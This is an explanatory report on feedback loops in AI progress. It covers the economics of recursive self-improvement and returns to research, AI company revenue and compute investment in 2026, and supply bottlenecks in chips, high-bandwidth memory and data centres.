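# Feedback loops in AI progress: investment in compute, AI-accelerated research, and robots building robots

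## What a feedback loop in AI progress is, and when it speeds up

A feedback loop is a process whose output becomes an input to its own next round. Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) involves several such loops. AI companies earn or raise money, spend it on computer chips, and use the chips to make better AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems now write most of the code inside those companies. Each generation of AI therefore does part of the work on the next. AI also helps engineers design chips, and robots may one day build chip factories. Whether these loops make progress faster and faster, or only keep it going, depends on a few quantities that economists can define exactly but have so far measured only roughly.

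### What goes into AI progress

To make a better AI model, a developer needs compute, algorithms, data and research labour. Compute is the computing work that chips can do, and developers use it to train models, run trained models and test research ideas. Algorithms are the methods a model uses to learn and work. Data is the material a model learns from, which was at first mostly text from the internet and now also includes exercises with checkable answers. Research labour is the work of finding better algorithms and preparing better data. People did almost all of this work until recently, and AI now does some of it.

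Algorithms and chips can partly stand in for each other. If a new method reaches the same result with a third of the compute, a developer gains about as much as from buying three times as many chips. Researchers therefore combine the two into one figure, effective compute, which is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Twice the chips and three times the efficiency make six times the effective compute.

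Both factors have grown quickly. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that algorithms alone brought a 700-fold gain between 2019 and 2026, measured by the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) put the growth of effective compute at about tenfold a year and attribute half of recent progress to chips and half to software, which works out to a little over threefold a year from each. But part of the apparent progress in algorithms may depend on the growth in chips over the same period, because the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high compute and rather small ones at low compute.

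### Four loops

In the investment loop, AI earns revenue or attracts investment with the prospect of it, and this money pays for more chips and data centres, which make AI better and more widely used. Expected revenue matters as much as actual revenue at present. Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investors, rather than customers, finance most of the leading developers' spending.

In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and methods that developers use to build the next AI. This loop doesn't require new chips.

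In the chip technology loop, AI does research and design work for the semiconductor industry, at firms such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips; TSMC, which manufactures them; and ASML, which builds the machines that print their circuits. If AI does this work well, each chip gets better, and developers can use the better chips to train better AI.

In the chip production loop, AI and robots increase the number of chips rather than their quality. They build and run the factories, mines and power plants needed to make more chips, which are then used to train AI that designs better robots.

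*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, leaves the investment loop aside and argues that AI will take over the other three loops in order, first software, then chip technology, then chip production. Software work is entirely digital and AI companies do it themselves, so they can observe their own staff and generate any training data they lack. Chip technology is also mostly thinking and designing, but the tasks vary more, ideas have to be tested in physical experiments, and much of the skill passes from master to apprentice in firms that do not build AI. Chip production comes last because it needs capable robots throughout a long supply chain, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI.

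The time for one turn follows the same order. Training a new leading model takes about three months, though developers can improve an existing model much faster by training it further or building better tools around it. A new chip technology takes many months, because factories have to adopt it and then produce a stock of the new chips. Building a chip factory takes years. These averages cover quite different cases. A factory can often start producing a new Nvidia design without delay, whereas an advance at ASML requires building a new machine and fitting it into a production line first. AI may also shorten these times.

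The investment loop does not fit into this ranking because it needs no automated researchers. It is already running. Cunningham and colleagues expect loops through the wider economy to be slower than the loop through software.

### Good's argument and the gap in it

The idea that such a loop could run away is sixty years old. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good reasoned that this machine "could design even better machines" and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

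Good's argument does not show that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, the second designs one 5% better, the third 2.5%, and so on. Every machine is better than its maker, as Good required, and the series can go on forever, yet no machine is ever even 25% better than the first. Good showed that a loop would exist, but not how much each round would add.

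There are good reasons to expect each round to bring a smaller gain than the last. An idea can be found only once, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples that helped a great deal but that AI research has already used up: removing duplicate passages from web text, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on. In other fields, such as computer hardware, farming and drug development, it has taken more and more researchers to keep progress at a constant rate.

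Chan and colleagues list three further frictions. Compute for experiments or data for training may run short. Some research tasks may be hard to automate and hold up the rest. And some steps, such as a long training run, take time no matter how clever the researcher is. Any of these could become a bottleneck, a scarce input that other inputs cannot replace and that therefore limits how fast the whole process can go.

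### The research equation

Economists have a standard way to set ideas getting harder against researchers getting more numerous. It comes from Charles Jones's work of 1995 on economic growth, and most recent models of AI progress start from it:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × R^λ

Here A is the level of the technology, meaning the efficiency of AI software, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. R is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) is an elasticity, the percentage by which progress speeds up when research effort rises by one per cent. Doubling research effort doubles the speed of progress if λ = 1, but less than doubles it if λ is below 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate and hinder one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, A^(−β) × R^λ, so if β = 1, the same research effort produces half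 the percentage growth once A has doubled.

The ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β, is called the returns to research. It is the number of times the technology's efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Efficiency's growth rate stays constant only if the fall in A^(−β) offsets the rise in R^λ, which happens when A grows λ/β times as fast as R. Comparing the two growth rates therefore gives a measure of r. If research effort and efficiency both triple every year, r is 1.

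So far R comes from outside, from companies hiring people. Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R turns the equation into

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

with c a constant. The growth rate is then c × A^(λ−β). It rises as A rises if λ is larger than β, in other words if r is greater than 1. If r is exactly 1 the growth rate stays where it is, and if r is below 1 it falls. Tadepalli explains the threshold as a budget: above one, each doubling of research effort more than pays for the next doubling, and below one, each round of progress buys less than the next round costs.

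Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives a numerical example. A system with 200 units of input produces 20 units of output and puts a tenth of that output back, so its inputs grow by 1%. Later it has 400 units of input. If it now produces 40 units, it puts back 4 and growth is still 1%, so there is a feedback loop but no acceleration. If it produces 80, it puts back 8 and growth rises to 2%.

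The step from A to R is somewhat doubtful. It works when A means efficiency, since cheaper AI means more copies. But when progress means smarter AI, no one knows how many researchers a given gain is worth, and Chan and colleagues call their own assumption about this potentially questionable. Tadepalli objects to counting copies at all, because no number of first-year students can equal one outstanding researcher. In Tadepalli's model, AI must get cheaper to run fast enough and also take on a growing share of research tasks fast enough, and extra progress on one does not make up for too little on the other. The single threshold at r = 1 is best read as the condition for a simple case in which only ideas are scarce.

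### Three series of doublings

Suppose λ = 1, AI does all the research, there is no shortage of compute for experiments, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes 12 months. Under the formula Davidson and Houlden derive, each later doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

| Returns to research (r) | Months for each of the first five doublings | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
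|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | just under 40 months |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 | about 1,000 years |

With r = 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings would take only about 41 months in total. Economists call this explosive growth, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising and, in the equation, the technology reaches infinity on a definite date. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a steeper case in 1985, which Ord (2026) retells in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. In it, AI takes over the work of speeding up chips, and each doubling of chip speed makes the AI researchers twice as fast. The doublings take two years, then one year, then half a year, and chip speed reaches infinity after four years. This is the research equation with λ = 1 and β = 0, which means that ideas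 never get harder to find.

The rows differ enormously, even though the values of r that produce them are not far apart. Davidson and Houlden's range for r in AI software, 0.4 to 3.6, includes all three values.

Real loops hit limits long before infinity, so their acceleration is one stretch of an S-shaped curve. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects progress to become infinite, and in Davidson and Houlden's model, r falls with every doubling until progress stops at a ceiling. Human population is a fair precedent. Its doubling time fell from about 1,100 years, starting at 200 million people, to 660, 140, 60 and then 40, because more people also meant more inventors of better farming. Its growth has slowed since the late 1960s.

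The time for one turn of the loop also limits the pace of progress. In the first row of the table, the fifth doubling takes three months, about as long as a training run does today, and the ninth takes three weeks. To keep to that schedule, developers would have to train models in less and less time or get more than one doubling out of each run. Ord proves that growth can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the time for one turn shrinks towards zero fast enough. If that time has a floor, and Ord thinks it very likely does, progress may speed up for a while, settle into a very fast but steady exponential, and then level off. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar result with a different model, in which the development cycle limits the pace even if research effort increases.

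### Speed-up, steady growth and self-sustaining acceleration

AI can speed up research without starting a runaway loop. Suppose that AI takes over research and progress becomes eight times as fast overnight, which is Davidson and Houlden's middle estimate for the initial jump. Suppose also that r is 0.5 and that software efficiency used to double every 12 months. The next four doublings take 1.5, 3, 6 and 12 months, so by the fourth, progress is back to its old pace. This one-off speed-up is still a big event, since software becomes sixteen times as efficient in under two years instead of four, but it lasts only if something outside the loop sustains it.

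Exponential growth, in which each doubling takes the same time, can come from a loop with r at exactly 1, but it far more often comes from outside inputs that grow steadily. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if progress keeps speeding up while human labour, compute and all other outside inputs stay fixed.

Burtsev's model uses a number much like the reproduction number epidemiologists use for infections. It compares how much an improvement in AI adds to later research with how much harder the next improvement has become. When the number is above one, improvements multiply from one development cycle to the next. A graph of AI capabilities cannot show whether this is happening, because more money, chips or staff can speed up progress without changing the number, and a loop that has just passed one may look like ordinary growth for some time.

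The outside inputs have been growing fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the supply of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If research effort triples every year, software efficiency grows about 1.7-fold a year even when r is 0.5, for as long as the hiring and chip buying continue.

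## How AI revenue and investment pay for more computing power

Chip buying on today's scale depends on the investment loop. AI developers order the computing power, and other companies borrow to build the data centres. The loop is visible in company accounts, especially the prospectus that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public.

### One turn of the loop

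Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, fourteen times as much as a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that serving customers cost $2.4 billion, and that after partner fees and marketing the company kept about 66 cents of each dollar, or nearly $11 billion. Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing power for training, research and its own use of Claude. Revenue from customers therefore covered the compute that went into better models, with several billion dollars left for salaries and other costs.

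Getting the chips is the slow step in this feedback loop. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it has to guess how much it will sell, and it guessed too low. Its revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, because demand grew much faster than the capacity it had ordered. The company then had to rent more at short notice, which costs more. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, but an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million, which Anthropic blamed mainly on the expensive short-term compute.

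According to the filing, Anthropic still doesn't have enough compute to meet customer demand. New chips can therefore raise revenue immediately, before anyone uses them to train a better model.

Revenue growth seemed to be accelerating in early 2026. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the leading developers' combined revenue, excluding Google's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and then at a rate of eightfold a year. Todd suspected that the acceleration might only reflect Anthropic's growing share of the total, and that its growth might later fall to OpenAI's rate. Anthropic's growth had fallen to that rate by the third quarter, when both companies' revenue grew nearly 50% from the previous quarter, or about fivefold a year.

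### Spending ahead of revenue

Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, notes with surprise that Anthropic spent just $482 million on capital expenditure (long-lived assets such as data centres, chips and power plants) in the first half of 2026. Until recently, Anthropic left nearly all of this spending to the companies that rent computing power to it, so it appears in their accounts.

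Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent just over $200 billion in 2024, according to Goldman (2026), and $410 billion in 2025, according to Particle.news' *Tech Giants Map $725 Billion AI Buildout*. In July 2026, Morales, a writer for Tom's Hardware, put their expected 2026 spending at $745 billion. Some of the increase pays for more expensive parts rather than more machines. Microsoft linked $25 billion of its planned spending to higher chip prices.

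Commitments for later years are larger still. Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, reports Bloomberg's count that these four companies and Oracle have agreed to pay more than $3 trillion for data centres, leases and energy. Alphabet alone accounts for more than $1 trillion. According to *AI 基建掀起军备竞赛*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, $1.3 trillion of the total is future rent, $1.9 trillion is other purchases, and some of Meta's leases run for 30 years. The total also includes Meta's consumer devices and payments for licensed content, so it isn't comparable to a single year's capital expenditure.

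Alphabet and Meta are among the most profitable companies in the world, yet both now have negative free cash flow, which means they spend more cash on new assets than their operations bring in. Borrowing covers part of the gap. The large technology companies issued $194 billion of highly rated bonds in the first half of 2026, according to SentiSense's *Big Tech's $3 Trillion Hidden AI Commitments Spotlight Investment Surge*.

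OpenAI depends much more on expectations. Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. It spent more than two dollars for every dollar of revenue, which was still an improvement on the previous quarter. Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* warns against subtracting OpenAI's revenue from Anthropic's, because the two companies have historically counted revenue differently.

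Spending ahead of revenue makes sense if the demand arrives, because data centres take a long time to build. A developer that waited for the revenue before ordering would lack the capacity to serve new customers when they came. But developers are now betting very large sums. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five biggest compute deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives, while its third-quarter revenue works out to $68 billion a year. Investors have so far been willing to cover the difference. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 raised more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), about three times what its customers had paid it in the first nine months of the year.

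### How the loop can run backwards

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that Anthropic cannot leave most of its suppliers, even though its own customers can leave at any time. Tully counts $630 billion of compute contracts in the original filing and finds that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of them by value. If demand fell short, Anthropic would still owe payments on those contracts, its losses would grow, and investors would offer less money on worse terms. Anthropic would then order fewer chips for later years, and slower progress would give investors another reason to expect less.

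The trouble would spread beyond one developer. OpenAI and Anthropic account for over $1 trillion of the big cloud companies' roughly $2 trillion in outstanding orders, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*. The cloud companies are borrowing and signing leases partly because of these orders. Trouble could also start with the lenders. Anthropic's filing warns that its partners may fail to raise the money to buy chips. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* connects this risk to worries about debt across the industry. If they did fail to raise the money, the data centres would not get built even if customers wanted them.

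Investors' expectations have already slipped. Some cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion after it disclosed financial details at an investor event, and the Nasdaq, the technology-heavy American stock index, fell more than 11% between early October and the day of Anthropic's debut. The shares still sold above the company's target price range. This looks like a rise in the cost of capital rather than a reversal. In a reversal, installed chips would keep running, probably rented out at lower prices, so compute would stop growing well before it began to shrink.

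### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Alongside its public share sale, Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares privately to Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* reports. All seven buyers make chips, design them or rent them out. Anthropic intends to spend part of the proceeds on compute, so some of the money will return to these investors as revenue. For example, Anthropic is due to pay Broadcom about $161 billion over five years to rent AI chips, and AMD expects to sell Anthropic more than $20 billion of hardware.

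Critics call this circular because it can make demand look stronger than it is. Suppose a chip maker invests $1 billion in a customer, which spends all of it on the maker's chips. The maker reports $1 billion of sales, although no outside buyer has paid anything. It has swapped chips for shares, and if the shares prove worthless, it has given the chips away. The maker is also exposed to the customer in two ways, since bad news about the customer now hurts both its investment and its chip orders. The roles overlap further at Anthropic, where Amazon and Google own stakes in the company, sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

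Part of the defence is that the sum is relatively small. The $26 billion is about 3% of Anthropic's roughly $900 billion in commitments, and less than the $33 billion that customers paid Anthropic in nine months. If most of the money for chips comes from outside buyers, a supplier's stake is an ordinary investment in a customer with good prospects. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has defended the spending itself, comparing it to the early years of Amazon's cloud business, when the company built for years before demand caught up. The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI* replies that the earlier build-out cost a fraction of this one.

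A deal in which suppliers invest in their own customer is more harmfully circular the more the customer's spending depends on that investment. This is less of a concern for Anthropic than for OpenAI, because OpenAI's revenue covers less than half of its costs. Published accounts do not show how much either company would still spend if its suppliers stopped investing.

### What a $50 billion data centre must earn

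How much revenue would justify all this building? Take a data centre that costs $50 billion, with these assumptions:

- Chips and other equipment make up 80% of the cost, the share Tully gives. That is $40 billion, and after five years the equipment is worth nothing.
- The building and its power connection cost the other $10 billion and last 20 years.
- Owners and lenders want 10% a year on their money.
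- The centre draws one gigawatt around the clock at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $0.6 billion a year. Staff, repairs and insurance cost another $1.4 billion.
- Customers rent all of it from the first day at a constant price, and there are no taxes.

The yearly payments are calculated as for a mortgage. Paying off a cost C in equal instalments over n years at interest rate i takes C × i / (1 − (1 + i)^−n) a year. This gives $10.55 billion a year for the equipment and $1.17 billion for the building. With $2 billion of running costs, the owner needs about $13.7 billion a year.

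| Change to the assumptions | Yearly revenue the owner needs |
|---|---|
| None | $13.7 billion |
| Investors get their money back but no return | $10.5 billion |
| Chips last seven years | $11.4 billion |
| The centre earns and spends nothing in its first year | $17.2 billion |
| Chips last three years | $19.3 billion |

The lifetime of the chips matters most. Leaving the equipment idle for a year is also expensive, because it can earn money for only five years.

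This rent is only part of an AI company's costs. Based on figures in The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*, Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter was $9.9 billion, out of about $15.5 billion in operating costs, excluding a large charitable charge. With the same mix of costs, a company renting the whole centre would need about $21 billion a year from customers to break even.

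The $745 billion expected for 2026 would pay for about fifteen such centres, whose owners would together need around $200 billion a year. AI sales would not have to cover all of that, since the four companies also build for their older cloud and advertising businesses. But the figure covers only one year's construction, and each further year adds to it. *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big* reports an estimate by the consultants Bain & Co. that the build-out requires $2 trillion in annual AI revenue by 2030. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of just under $120 billion a year in the autumn of 2026, so they would have to increase their revenue about seventeenfold to reach that sum by themselves.

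### The GATE model

Payback calculations for a data centre leave out its effect on the wider economy. But if AI can do a large part of the world's work, the economy grows and can pay for more computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, modelled this larger loop in the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE). Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) introduces the model, and a technical paper of the same name, *GATE* (2025), describes its parts.

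The model starts with an imaginary planner for the whole world, who decides each year how much output people consume and how much is invested in chips and data centres, research on hardware and software, and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. The planner aims to make consumption over time as valuable as possible.

Investment then adds to effective compute. Better hardware improves only newly bought chips, while better software improves every chip in use. Research has diminishing returns, and physics limits how efficient chips can become. The planner also faces adjustment costs, so the faster it expands the stock of chips or other capital, the more of the money goes on the expansion itself. Without these costs, the planner could build decades' worth of data centres in one year.

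Effective compute in turn determines which tasks AI can do. More tasks become automatable when AI is trained with more compute or uses more compute per task when it runs. The model assumes that every task eventually becomes automatable.

In the GATE model, compute that is not used for training powers "digital workers", which produce output together with human workers, capital and natural resources. Tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so the tasks that AI cannot yet do limit the gains from automating the others. If AI supplies unlimited labour in half of all tasks and the people who used to do them stop working, the combined value of labour rises only about 2.9-fold under GATE's default setting for substitution. If those people move to the other half of the tasks, it rises about 5.8-fold. Part of the extra output then goes back into compute and research, and the cycle repeats.

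With the default settings of the model Epoch AI released in March 2025, investment in compute rises above 10% of world output, about 50 times its level at the time of release. Economic growth rises to between 2 and 20 times its recent average of 3% a year. Investment increases before output does, because the model's planner foresees the value of automation and moves resources out of ordinary capital to automate sooner. In the first year, the planner puts about a fifth of world output into AI, which Epoch AI calls unrealistic.

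### Objections to GATE and Epoch's reassessment

The economist Ben Golub, whose review Epoch AI published, recommends the GATE paper for a leading journal and especially praises how it separates hardware from software. Golub's main objection is that GATE holds constant how well AI and human work substitute for each other, when an AI that begins by helping experienced staff may later supervise or replace them. Golub suspects that many of the model's qualitative predictions would no longer hold if this assumption changed. GATE also leaves out new kinds of work that may appear as old ones disappear.

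The assumption of a planner is another weakness, because real investors face taxes and subsidies, cannot collect all the benefits of their research and do not bear all of its dangers. Golub thinks these distortions could shift the timing considerably, and also asks for a better justification of the adjustment costs. That justification matters for the investment loop because adjustment costs are a large part of what keeps the planner from spending even more at the start.

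Three months after the model's release, Potlogea and Ho (2025) reviewed it for Epoch AI in *AI and explosive growth redux*. They called its growth rate for 2027, 23% a year, far too high to be plausible. They also reported that the model's optimal investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about sixty times what the four big technology companies spent that year. The optimum is so high because the world pays about $50 trillion a year in wages, and automation might capture much of that.

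Potlogea and Ho then changed the model to make its results less extreme. They assumed that developers miss some of the benefits of their research, that investors are unsure how much AI could automate, and that displaced workers can't move to other tasks. With the first two changes, initial investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%. With all three, growth still reached 12% a year once AI could do 40% of tasks. They admit that they cannot fully explain why real investors spend so much less. They mention regulation, taxes and the cost of robots for physical work, and accept that investors may see something that the model gets wrong.

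GATE concludes that the world may be investing too little in AI, and that confidence either for or against explosive growth is misplaced. The second conclusion has better support than the first, because a model that misses actual investment by such a margin is weak evidence that investors are mistaken. Some economists object that the model ignores market power and the slow spread of new technology, while some AI researchers object that it doesn't allow for a rapid software loop. GATE does show that if AI can eventually do nearly all work, spending far above today's level can pay for itself.

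### The size of the economy as a ceiling

Whatever investors believe, they can't spend more than the world produces. The four companies' capital expenditure will grow about 1.8-fold in 2026, to $745 billion, if they keep to their plans. If it kept growing at that rate while world output grew 3% a year from $120 trillion, it would rise from 0.6% of world output in 2026 to about 10% in 2031 and more than 100% in 2036. Long before then, it would have to draw workers, materials and savings away from nearly everything else.

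AI can raise this ceiling on investment by enlarging the economy. But once AI investment reaches the largest share of output that people will accept, it can grow only as fast as output does. To keep up today's pace of investment growth, the world economy would then have to grow 80% a year, which is more than the 60% at the top of GATE's range (twenty times the usual 3%).

Compute could still grow faster than spending, because chips get cheaper. Todd estimates that the price of compute has historically fallen by about 30% a year, so a dollar buys 1.43 times as much as the year before. If spending grew only 3% a year, the compute it bought would still grow nearly 1.5-fold a year, compared with about 2.6-fold if spending kept growing 1.8-fold a year. But prices are not guaranteed to keep falling. Todd found that they rose by 30% over four months in early 2026.

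## What limits the building of data centres, chips and power supply

Computing power became more expensive in early 2026 because developers had the money to buy more chips than suppliers could provide. The designer of an AI chip, most often Nvidia, buys processors and packaging from TSMC and memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. All of these manufacturers depend on ASML's machines. Extra spending can therefore add computing power only as fast as the slowest of these suppliers can expand.

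### How fast the world's computing power is growing

Growth in the world's AI chips has averaged about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip production*. That average includes the rush of 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold a year. Epoch AI finds that these additions have grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and its *AI scaling* gives 2.6-fold as the latest yearly growth in total capacity. The lower figures are a better guide to the next few years. Growth may still be slowing, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

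Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, chip makers had sold computing power equal to about 20 million Nvidia H100s, the leading AI chip of 2023. Installation takes months, so perhaps only 12 to 16 million of these were running. If the total sold grew 2.6-fold a year, it would reach about 52 million by the end of 2026.

The leading developers' computing power has grown faster than the world total because they have taken a larger share of it. OpenAI's grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together held 20% of the world's computing power and their share grew by a third each year, they would hold about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, their computing power could grow hardly any faster than chip production. To sustain fourfold growth, the world would have to more than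 double its spending on AI hardware every year.

### From packaging to chip factories

An AI chip is a package in which processors sit next to stacks of memory on a thin layer of silicon with very fine wiring. TSMC assembles most of these packages with a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). In late 2024 and early 2025, this packaging step was the main constraint on AI chip production. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) shows that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output.

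TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity. Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain* gives forecasts by the research firm TrendForce of about 75,000 wafers a month in 2025 and 120,000 to 130,000 by the end of 2026. The shortfall should shrink over 2026 from about 20% of demand to about 10%, according to techsoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (2026). StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026) puts packaging, testing and circuit masks together at 10 to 20% of TSMC's capital expenditure, against 70 to 80% for advanced chip-making.

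The shortage moved to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it working. Newer chips carry more of it, with 288 gigabytes on Nvidia's B300 compared with 141 on the earlier H200. The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM made up about $20 billion of the increase. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron have effectively sold out of HBM, and Epoch AI expects it to remain the bottleneck through 2027.

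According to upcurious's *Which AI Bottleneck Matters Most Right Now?*, a gigawatt of Rubin chips takes roughly 170,000 memory wafers and 55,000 processor wafers. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data centres at the end of 2025 and expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If it adds ten gigawatts of Rubin chips, it will need about 1.7 million memory wafers and 550,000 processor wafers.

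Processors have been easier to get, because AI used few of them compared with phones and computers. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* finds that the four designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM by value in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor production. They could get more processors by outbidding phone makers, without waiting for a new factory. But if AI's use of advanced wafers doubled every year while total production grew 30% a year, AI's share would reach 44% in 2028 and 100% in 2030.

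*Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence* (capitalregimeintelligence, 2026) reports that ASML plans to raise its production capacity for its two most important types of chipmaking machine by about 30% in 2027. Chip makers wait 12 to 18 months for delivery. The machines they already own keep working, so ASML's output limits how fast they can add production rather than how much they produce today. They can also get more computing power out of each wafer with better designs.

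TSMC largely determines the world's supply of advanced processors, and it is expanding faster than ever. It has nearly 25 projects under way, according to 张's *台积电法说会* (2026). Over the next few years it will build 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan and another five or six abroad. Its capacity for 2-nanometre chips, its newest type, should more than double in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026).

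New chip factories still start production long after they are announced. TSMC announced another 3-nanometre factory in October 2026 and expects it to start mass production in the first half of 2028. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that the company kept its 2026 capital expenditure at $60 billion to $64 billion while raising its sales forecast. That is about 8% of the combined capital expenditure expected from Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft in the same year.

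### The memory shortage

Memory is the clearest case so far of AI demand running into a supply that can't grow quickly. According to @IT's *「安価なメモリ」の時代は終焉へ*, the research firm IDC expected the supply of DRAM, the working memory of phones, computers and servers, to grow just 16% in 2026, and the supply of NAND flash, which stores files, just 17%. Both figures are below past averages. IDC (2025) also says that memory makers had moved production from ordinary memory to the kinds that AI data centres use, which earn more.

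Average prices rose 47% for DRAM and 63% for NAND in the second quarter of 2026. AI orders and multi-year contracts now take up about half of memory makers' available capacity, according to Mediasat's *IDC* (2026), which reports on IDC's forecast of December 2026. Phone and computer makers have to compete for the rest.

| IDC's forecast | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
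| Average smartphone price | about $455 | $586 | $682 |
| PCs shipped | about 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |

Cheap phones are affected most, because memory is a larger part of their cost. IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. Counterpoint Research expects total phone shipments to fall 6% in 2027, about half the drop IDC expects, according to Bez Kabli's *IDC cuts 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by 105 million* (2026).

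Memory prices create a feedback loop that slows growth. More spending on AI raises the price of memory, so each dollar buys less computing power. Higher prices also free up memory for AI by driving phone buyers out of the market, but only a limited amount. If AI has about half of the supply, taking all the rest would double its memory only once, and additions of computing power have been doubling every nine months.

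Memory makers have good reasons to build more slowly than their customers would like. They were losing money in 2023 and stopped building new factories. Most of a factory's cost is already spent by the time it opens, so in a glut each maker keeps producing and prices collapse. A shortage is very profitable, and IDC expects memory makers' revenue to grow four- to fivefold in 2026. If a maker with a third of the market adds a tenth to world supply, its own output rises 30%. But if the extra supply lowers the price by 20%, its revenue rises only 4%, and it has a new factory to pay for.

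Customers can make expansion safer for suppliers by taking on part of the risk. Some large cloud providers have secured memory through 2030 and 2031, according to ChannelNews' *Smartphone Prices Could Jump 30% In 2027 As AI Fuels Memory Shortage* (2026). Major customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the ASML machines for them.

It takes about three years for a rise in prices to lead to a working factory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the bottleneck in early 2025. Micron expects the first wafers from its new factory in Idaho in mid-2027, and from a new NAND factory in Singapore in the second half of 2028. IDC now expects no relief before then, and thinks that AI and servers will get the new capacity first. In February 2026, IDC analysts Popal and Jeronimo (2026) projected that memory prices would stabilise by mid-2027. The expected end of the shortage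 has therefore moved back by about a year in ten months.

### Buildings, power and permits

Data centres take less time to build than chip factories. The largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built its first Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days. Other projects take much longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a lead time of four to five years for Meta's Hyperion, which will draw more than 1.5 gigawatts.

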